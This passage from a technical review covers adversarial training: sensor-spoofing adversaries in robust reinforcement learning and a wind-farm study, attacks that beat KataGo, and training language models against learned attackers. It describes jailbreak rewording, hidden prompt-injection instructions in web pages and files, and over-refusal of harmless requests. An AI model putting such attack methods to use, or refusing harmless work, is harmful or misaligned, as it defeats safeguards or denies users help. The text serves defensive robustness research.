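In the three-state game, a protagonist that moves only when it sees state 1 has a worst-case value of 0 in every state. In state 1, moving is therefore worth 1 and staying is worth 0. The adversary loses 1 if it shows the true state and nothing if it shows state 2, so it can find the best disguise using the protagonist's critic. This shortcut does not carry over directly to RARL, where a push changes the next state even if the protagonist's action stays the same.

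Like QARL, VALT uses a softened adversary. It shows o with probability proportional to

```
p(o | s) · exp( −V(s, o) / α )
```

Here p is a fixed distribution over the permitted readings, V(s, o) is the protagonist's value if it sees o, including a bonus for randomness, and α is the temperature. The VALT-SOFT version trains a network to imitate this distribution, while the VALT-EPS version mixes random readings with the worst reading found by gradient search.

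The identity holds for a fixed protagonist policy. The proof assumes that the values are bounded and that p covers every reading the adversary might use. It also requires the evaluation operator to be a contraction, which the paper proves for both versions. With a learned critic, the accuracy of the critic's estimates limits how strong the adversary can be.

The next table gives the lowest average return over all attacks, with millions of simulated steps in brackets. The ATLA, VALT-SOFT and VALT-EPS runs include a sensitivity penalty except on Walker2d. "Alternating SAC" trains an SAC protagonist against a PPO adversary.

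| Method | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLA | 1,806 (10) | 2,359 (10) | 3,504 (10) | 2,408 (20) |
| Alternating SAC | 3,198 (5.5) | 1,343 (6.5) | 1,823 (6) | −354 (13) |
| SAC with penalty, no adversary | 2,947 (0.5) | 5,180 (1.5) | 2,026 (1) | 68 (3) |
| VALT-EPS | 3,212 (0.5) | 3,442 (1.5) | 4,647 (1) | 1,487 (3) |
| VALT-SOFT | 2,986 (0.5) | 4,981 (1.5) | 3,584 (1) | 2,757 (3) |

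VALT needs about 7 to 20 times fewer steps than ATLA, but part of that reduction comes from SAC, which reuses old data. Compared with alternating SAC, which is a fairer comparison, VALT saves the 5 million steps used to train the adversary, or 10 million on Ant. The robustness gains are less consistent. Plain SAC, with no penalty or adversary, already scored 2,979 on Hopper, and the penalty alone did best on Walker2d.

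No one has proved that the full loop converges. The paper's improvement theorem guarantees that a new policy does at least as well as the old one against the adversary that was fixed during the update. The theorem also assumes that one policy can meet the update condition in every true state, which may be impossible when different states share an observation.

The theorem does not prevent cycling even where it applies. If both players choose their best options without softening, evaluating the worst case and then improving against that adversary produces the same two-policy cycle in the three-state game. Softening may damp the cycle, as it does in matching pennies at high temperatures, but neither the identity nor the improvement theorem establishes how much softening is enough.

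VALT's replay buffer also brings back the problem of outdated data. In experiments, collecting data only under false readings made VALT-SOFT too pessimistic on Ant and ruined training. An even mix of true and false readings generally worked well.

### An arms race on a wind farm

In *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*, Quick, Nilsen and colleagues (2026) tested every stored protagonist against every stored adversary, a procedure called cross-play. Their simulated wind farm has two turbines, one behind the other. Turning the front turbine slightly away from the wind can steer its wake past the rear one. The protagonist controls the turbines' angles, and its reward is the percentage gain in power over a baseline that doesn't steer.

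The adversary sees the true state and falsifies wind speed by up to 4 metres per second, wind direction by up to 10 degrees, and the angle and power readings within similar limits. The wind speed error can be more than half the true wind speed, which is only 6 to 7 metres per second. Each error can change by at most a tenth of its limit per step.

The researchers compared three ways of training with PPO:

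- In the *arms race*, the players take turns, and each trains only against the latest opponent.
- In *synthetic self-play*, each protagonist trains against all earlier adversaries and ordinary random sensor noise, drawn with equal probability.
- In *self-play*, both players learn at the same time.

The final comparison used the controller from each method with the highest average score over all adversaries. In tests against the strongest adversary from each method, the arms-race controller's worst result was a gain of 7.9 per cent. A controller trained on random noise lost 39 per cent in its worst test. One adversary made that controller turn the turbines so far that a real turbine would probably have broken, partly by reporting that the rear turbine produced no power.

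The 7.9 per cent does not estimate W(π), because Quick and colleagues did not train a new adversary against the finished controller. In the arms race, adversaries consistently dominated the protagonists they had trained against. The researchers also warn that other random seeds would almost certainly give different results.

### Telling cycling from progress

The three-state game shows what pure cycling looks like in a cross-play table. Adversary 1 is the best response to protagonist 1, protagonist 2 is the best response to adversary 1, and so on:

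| | Adversary 1 | Adversary 2 | Adversary 3 | Adversary 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Protagonist 1** | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| **Protagonist 2** | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| **Protagonist 3** | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| **Protagonist 4** | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The diagonal stays at 0, which makes training look settled. Each protagonist also scores 100 against the adversary just before it, so every round looks successful. Only the full rows show that protagonist 3 loses to adversary 1, which protagonist 2 had beaten. If training were making progress, later protagonists would keep beating old adversaries, and the lowest entry in each row would tend to rise.

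The wind-farm table has extra columns for true readings and random noise, and an extra row for PyWake, a controller that plans with a wake simulation. Quick and colleagues describe these patterns:

| Comparison | Arms race | Synthetic self-play | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protagonist against adversary from the same iteration | Does not settle | Does not settle | Settles with the adversary dominant |
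| Protagonist with true readings | Lowest at iteration 4, recovers after 6 | Best in most iterations, drops after 8 | Dips early, slowly recovers |
| Adversary against PyWake | Weaker than at the start | Weaker than at the start | Strongest of the three |

Alternating training did not produce steady progress. Few protagonists beat the baseline against a broad range of adversaries. Protagonist 6 could no longer cope with random noise, and protagonist 9 could no longer work with true readings. The adversaries also lost some of their earlier ability, since later ones fooled PyWake less than the first did. The researchers singled out protagonist 7 as robust, and it came before protagonist 9, so the latest policy was not the one to deploy.

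These losses could occur even if the game doesn't force a cycle. In the three-state game, any memoryless protagonist that beats one disguise completely must fail against another. But on the wind farm, controller 7 did well against the strongest adversaries from all three methods, so one policy can handle them all. Forgetting by the networks is therefore a plausible explanation for the later failures. To distinguish forgetting from a forced cycle, the researchers could continue training controller 7 against a mixture of old adversaries. If it still lost to some of them after long training, the conflict might come from the game itself or from limits on what the network can represent.

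Quick and colleagues interpret the plateau in self-play as convergence to a state where the adversary dominates. The three-state table shows that a plateau on the diagonal is weak evidence for this. Comparing the plateau with the baseline is a better check. A controller that never steers scores 0 regardless of the sensor readings, so if the plateau is below 0, the protagonist could improve by doing nothing and the pair is not at an equilibrium. PyWake has a similar safeguard built in, because sensor errors can at worst reduce its performance to the baseline.

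Cross-play between ten protagonists and ten adversaries, with five episodes per pair, takes 100,000 control steps, fewer than the 250,000 in one training iteration. But the lowest entry in a row is only an optimistic estimate of W(π), because the table includes only the adversaries that training produced.

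## Repeated training against learned attackers in Go and in language models

Researchers have also repeatedly trained Go programs and language models against learned adversaries, on a much larger scale. In Go, the protagonist already plays far better than any human. A language model has to refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones. Papers in both fields usually call the adversary the attacker and the protagonist the defender or victim.

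### Attackers that beat KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. KataGo, an open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself and searches ahead before each move. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches. A version from late 2023 needs about 64 visits per move to play at a superhuman level.

Winning about half its games in self-play doesn't show that a program has reached an equilibrium, because other opponents may still beat it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though it loses to amateurs. It gets KataGo to surround a small group with a ring of stones, then captures the whole ring. KataGo doesn't defend against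 this, whereas a human would capture the small group first. The attack also beat other superhuman Go programs without further training.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of the self-play games from positions with such rings. By December 2023 the original attacker no longer won any games. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new attackers against the improved program. One won 65 per cent of games at 4,096 visits with another ring. The other won 91 per cent at 512 visits with a new trick. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recovering.

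The developer added positions from both attacks to the training data. By May 2024 the new ring attacker's win rate had fallen to 3 per cent, and the other attacker won none of 200 games. Tseng and colleagues fine-tuned an older attacker for another 293 GPU-days (days of computation on one V100 graphics processor). It used a larger ring and won 75 per cent of games at 4,096 visits and 56 per cent at 65,536.

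### Nine rounds of attack and defence

In a separate experiment, Tseng and colleagues automated the arms race. They started from the 2022 version of KataGo (defender 0) and the original attacker (attacker 0):

```
for n = 1 to 9
    defender n ← defender n−1, trained on 82% self-play
                 and 18% games against attacker n−1
    attacker n ← attacker n−1, trained against defender n
```

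The opponent stays frozen in each phase. Defence training stops when the win rate levels off. Attack training stops when the attacker wins most games at a chosen amount of search or uses up its compute budget.

| Round | Defender, GPU-days | Attacker, GPU-days | Most visits the attacker trained against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
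| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |
| Total | 282 | 5,114 | |

Learning to beat a known attacker was cheap, while finding the next attack took 18 times as much compute overall.

With at least 16 visits, each defender usually beat the attacker it had trained against and all earlier ones. Attackers likewise tended to beat earlier defenders. This is the opposite of the cycling in the three-state game's cross-play table. One likely reason is that the defender's training data included games from all previous rounds. This made the procedure somewhat like fictitious play, although each attacker trained against only the newest defender.

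The final defender was still easy to beat. Attacker 8, the last one it had trained against, won only about 3 per cent of games at 300 visits. Three attackers that it had never faced did much better:

| Attacker | Starting point | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 9 | Attacker 8 | – | 59% | 42% |
| New attacker 1 | Early version of the original attacker | 81% | 4% | – |
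| New attacker 2 | Original attacker | 91% | 5% | – |

All three attackers used rings again, with different stones inside or around them. To a human these are minor variations that the same simple defence can stop, but the defender had not learned a general rule. The trick with the two stones was the only new kind of attack Tseng and colleagues found, and it worked against KataGo's own defence rather than this one.

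Tseng and colleagues report that new attacker 1 used 5 per cent as much compute as the defender (1,401 GPU-days against 28,296). The defender's total includes KataGo's original training, which accounts for most of it. The defence phases themselves took 282 GPU-days, about a fifth of what the attacker used.

The training that made KataGo more robust also weakened its ordinary play. With equal search, the original KataGo beat the final defender in 66 per cent of games.

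Tseng and colleagues also tested whether the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. They trained a Go program with a vision transformer instead, and an attacker still beat it in 78 per cent of games at 65,536 visits, again with a ring. They suspect the weakness comes from self-play training, because an opponent with the same blind spot never exploits it.

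### Three explanations for the failed defence

The training may not have converged, it may have settled on a local solution, or the attackers may have had too little compute to expose the remaining weaknesses. The Go experiment provides some evidence about each possibility.

The cross-play results are evidence against cycling within the nine rounds, since later defenders could still beat old attackers. But the procedure had not converged to an equilibrium, because attacker 9 still found a way to win. The researchers stopped when they ran out of compute, so the results don't show whether more rounds would have led to an equilibrium.

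There is stronger evidence that some attackers got stuck. Attackers 5, 6 and 8 did poorly against their own defenders, but attacker 9 later beat all three defenders, even at 4,096 visits. So better attacks existed in those rounds, and training had not found them. Anyone who stopped after round 8 and tested only with attacker 8 would have concluded that the defence worked.

Limited compute could explain the poor results of attackers 6 and 8, which trained for only about 300 GPU-days each. It is a less convincing explanation for attacker 5, which trained for 862 GPU-days and never got beyond 32 visits. Attacker 9 trained for longer than all three, but its training settings were also closer to those of the final tests, so its success does not show whether the extra compute was responsible.

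Two further tests would help separate these explanations. Training the weak attackers for longer would show whether they needed more compute, and training several attackers from different starting points with the same budget would show how often training gets stuck. Even a long plateau would not prove that an attacker is stuck, because the original attacker made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found the ring attack.

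### PATROL and its convergence claim

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *PATROL*, also argue that repeated retraining need not converge, even in simple zero-sum games. Their method, presented at the USENIX Security conference, aims directly at an equilibrium. It keeps K pairs of policies and repeats the following steps:

```
for each pair (π, σ):
    σ* ← the stored adversary that does best against π
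    π* ← the stored protagonist that does best against σ
    train π against σ*
    train σ against π*
```

At the end, it plays all the stored policies against each other and selects the strongest for each side. The main experiments use K = 2.

The convergence theorem assumes a bounded learning rate and a smooth value function. Under these assumptions, neither player can gain more than ε by deviating from the final pair of strategies, where ε is the error of the learned value function. According to Guo and colleagues, the result holds even if the payoff is neither concave for the maximising player nor convex for the minimising one.

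The explanation relies on the gap J(π\*, σ) − J(π, σ\*), which training reduces while π\* and σ\* stay fixed. But the next round chooses new opponents, and the gap can grow again. Suppose PATROL stores A and B for the protagonist and X and Y for the adversary in the 3×3 game, and trains each policy to a best response. A and B swap, as do X and Y, so the stored policies are the same as before, the gap returns to 4, and training never finds the equilibrium (C, Z). This example shows that the shrinking gap is not enough to prove convergence, but it doesn't disprove the theorem, because full best responses may violate the limit on the learning rate.

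Small steps can instead leave training stuck. One of the test games is θ²ω² − θω, the game with false solutions that Kamalaruban and colleagues also used. If every stored pair starts at a false solution, exact gradient steps never move any of them away. The theorem therefore also needs suitable starting points or a way to escape local solutions, and its stated conditions include neither.

Guo and colleagues report that PATROL was more robust than self-play against newly trained attackers in simulated-robot contests, Pong and StarCraft II. This is evidence that choosing the strongest stored opponent helps, even if it does not guarantee an equilibrium.

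### Training language models against attackers

A typical training round for a language model starts with a harmful or harmless request. The attacker rewrites the request without changing its purpose, the defender responds, and a third model judges the response. The attacker succeeds if the defender gives a harmful response or, in some versions, refuses a harmless request.

Training can cycle even in this short game. Suppose harmful and harmless requests can share the same ambiguous wording, and the attacker uses that wording only when it helps the attack. If the defender refuses ambiguous requests, the attacker words harmless ones ambiguously to provoke unnecessary refusals. The defender learns to answer them, so the attacker switches to wording harmful ones ambiguously, and the defender goes back to refusing. The cycle is the same as in matching pennies, and the defender alternates between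 giving harmful help and refusing too much.

Three recent systems train both sides at the same time:

| | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame | GPT-Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks | One network plays both roles | Separate attacker and defender | One attacker against several defenders |
| Attacker's reward | Opposite of the defender's, plus terms for format and faithful rewriting | Harmful help on harmful requests, refusal on harmless ones | A valid successful attack |
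| Defender's reward | Safe answers without unnecessary refusals, plus a format term | Safe answers to harmful requests, helpful answers to harmless ones | Resisting the attack and completing the original task |

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Self-RedTeam with a theorem about zero-sum games. The theorem assumes that refusing always earns the defender a reward of 0, so the equilibrium value must be at least 0. At an equilibrium, no prompt can push the defender's reward below that value, so the judge rates every response as safe. The theorem does not show that training reaches an equilibrium, and the judge can make mistakes. The actual training game is also not exactly zero-sum, because it includes added reward terms.

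*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) argues against zero-sum rewards because they let the attacker win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. In the paper's method, AdvGame, the attacker instead tries to make the defender treat a harmful request as harmless or a harmless request as harmful.

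The AdvGame paper claims that its game has a unique equilibrium because the defender's best response to each prompt doesn't depend on the attacker. The best response is independent of the attacker if the prompt reveals the original request. If the wording is ambiguous, the best response depends on how often the attacker uses that wording for harmful requests. The claim also assumes that the defender can choose its response to every possible prompt separately, which a neural network cannot do.

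### Measured robustness

Paulus and colleagues compared the two methods on Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with about seven billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded, except in the last row:

| Test | Original model | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, fixed attacks | 31.6 | 16.8 | 4.7 |
| WildJailbreak, fixed attacks | 69.6 | 41.1 | 8.5 |
| PAIR, a language model that revises its attacks | 45.0 | 37.2 | 7.2 |
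| GCG, a gradient search over text | 61.6 | 23.4 | 25.3 |
| AdvGame's own attacker, ten tries | 55.6 | 40.9 | 11.3 |
| Harmless WildJailbreak requests answered | 100.0 | 98.4 | 94.4 |

AdvGame did much better on most tests, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of the rewards. AdvGame also uses separate networks, a different training algorithm and a judge that compares two responses instead of scoring each one.

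In Liu and colleagues' own tests, Self-RedTeam reduced PAIR's success rate against the same model from 30.5 to 18.5 per cent. X-Teaming, which plans attacks over several turns of conversation, still succeeded 80 per cent of the time, down from 88 per cent before training.

Refusals of harmless requests varied widely between models. AdvGame reduced the share of harmless WildJailbreak requests that Llama3.1-8B answered from 98.8 to 69.9 per cent, much more than the "slightly decreased compliance" that Paulus and colleagues describe. They measured 72.8 per cent for a Llama model that they trained with Self-RedTeam's code, while Liu and colleagues reported 93.6 per cent for theirs, though the two groups used different judges. Liu and colleagues' figure fell to 52.8 per cent when the model could not reason privately before responding.

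Training for robustness can also make a model worse at ordinary conversation. When Qwen2.5-14B was trained with Self-RedTeam's game rewards alone, its win rate on an instruction-following test fell from 36.9 to 21.0 per cent. Mixing in ordinary training examples raised the win rate to 38.1 per cent, but it also raised the success rate of WildJailbreak's attacks from 27 to 37 per cent.

### Joint updates and their stability

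Both papers criticise training the attacker and defender in alternation, but neither isolates the effect of updating them jointly instead. AdvGame's ablations vary the attacker, the judge and how the training data are generated. Self-RedTeam's ablations compare joint training with training only one side. Testing whether joint updates help would require a comparison with an alternating version that uses the same rewards and compute.

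The small games give no general reason to prefer joint updates. On f(x, y) = xy, simultaneous steps spiral outwards while alternating steps stay bounded. A penalty that pulls each player towards a reference policy can stop the spiral, and both methods use one. If each player's gradient step on xy also includes a pull of strength β towards 0, simultaneous steps of size η converge when

```
η  <  2β / (1 + β²)
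```

At β = 0.1 and η = 0.1, the distance from the equilibrium falls to about 61 per cent of its starting value after 100 steps.

The penalty also changes the equilibrium. In AdvGame, the defender's ideal probability for a response is proportional to its probability under the original model times exp(R/β), where R is the reward. At β = 0.1, a response whose reward drops by 1 becomes about 22,000 times less likely relative to the others, but its probability never reaches zero.

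The ablations suggest that how AdvGame generates data matters more than whether its attacker learns. AdvGame normally generates its training text using running averages of the two networks' weights. When Paulus and colleagues used the latest networks instead, the success rate of WildJailbreak's attacks rose from 8.5 to 49.5 per cent. When the attacker learned only the required format, the rate rose from 8.5 to 16.6 per cent.

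Another version of AdvGame used GRPO, an algorithm that learns from numerical scores for groups of responses. Training was erratic: rewards fluctuated strongly and the defender's validation performance declined. This version also used a different kind of judge, and Paulus and colleagues caution that better tuning or rewards might fix the problem.

An attacker trained against a fixed defender can lose variety. Liu and colleagues' attacker ended up using a single tactic in 86.3 per cent of its attacks when trained this way, but with joint training no tactic accounted for more than 30 per cent. The collapse makes sense because a best response to a fixed opponent doesn't need to be varied. Training a defender on that attacker's output exposes it to only a narrow range of attacks.

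OpenAI uses several defenders partly to avoid such specialisation. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that hides instructions in material the defender reads while working, such as web pages and files. The attacker can test and revise an attack on the defender before submitting it, which should bring the attacker closer to a best response. The training used about as much compute as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning runs.

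Wallace and colleagues call the training "healthy and stable" and plot the attacker's success against one defender over time. This curve measures the joint value, which can look steady even during a cycle. The results on older models are more informative. OpenAI had used earlier versions of the attacker to train every production model since GPT-5.2, yet GPT-Red found working attacks against all GPT-5 models up to GPT-5.5. This could be due to greater attacker compute, better training methods, or the models having learned to stop only the earlier attacks.

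### Testing with freshly trained attackers

Testing a defender against a single attacker can overstate its worst-case value W(π), especially if that attacker is the last one used in training, because the defender has just learned to beat it. In Go, attacker 8 won only 3 per cent of games against the defender, while new attacker 2 won 91 per cent, although the two figures come from slightly different amounts of search. Similarly, in language models, Liu and colleagues' defender-only training quickly reached near-perfect safety on its fixed training attacks, but Qwen2.5-14B trained this way still failed on 51 per cent of WildJailbreak's harmful prompts.

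A fresh attacker gives a better estimate, but it can also miss weaknesses. At 4,096 visits, attacker 9 won 59 per cent of games against the final defender, while the two new Go attackers won only 4 and 5 per cent. Testing with only the new attackers would have suggested that more search had largely solved the problem. A useful test therefore needs several attackers with different starting points, and the results should include their compute budgets.
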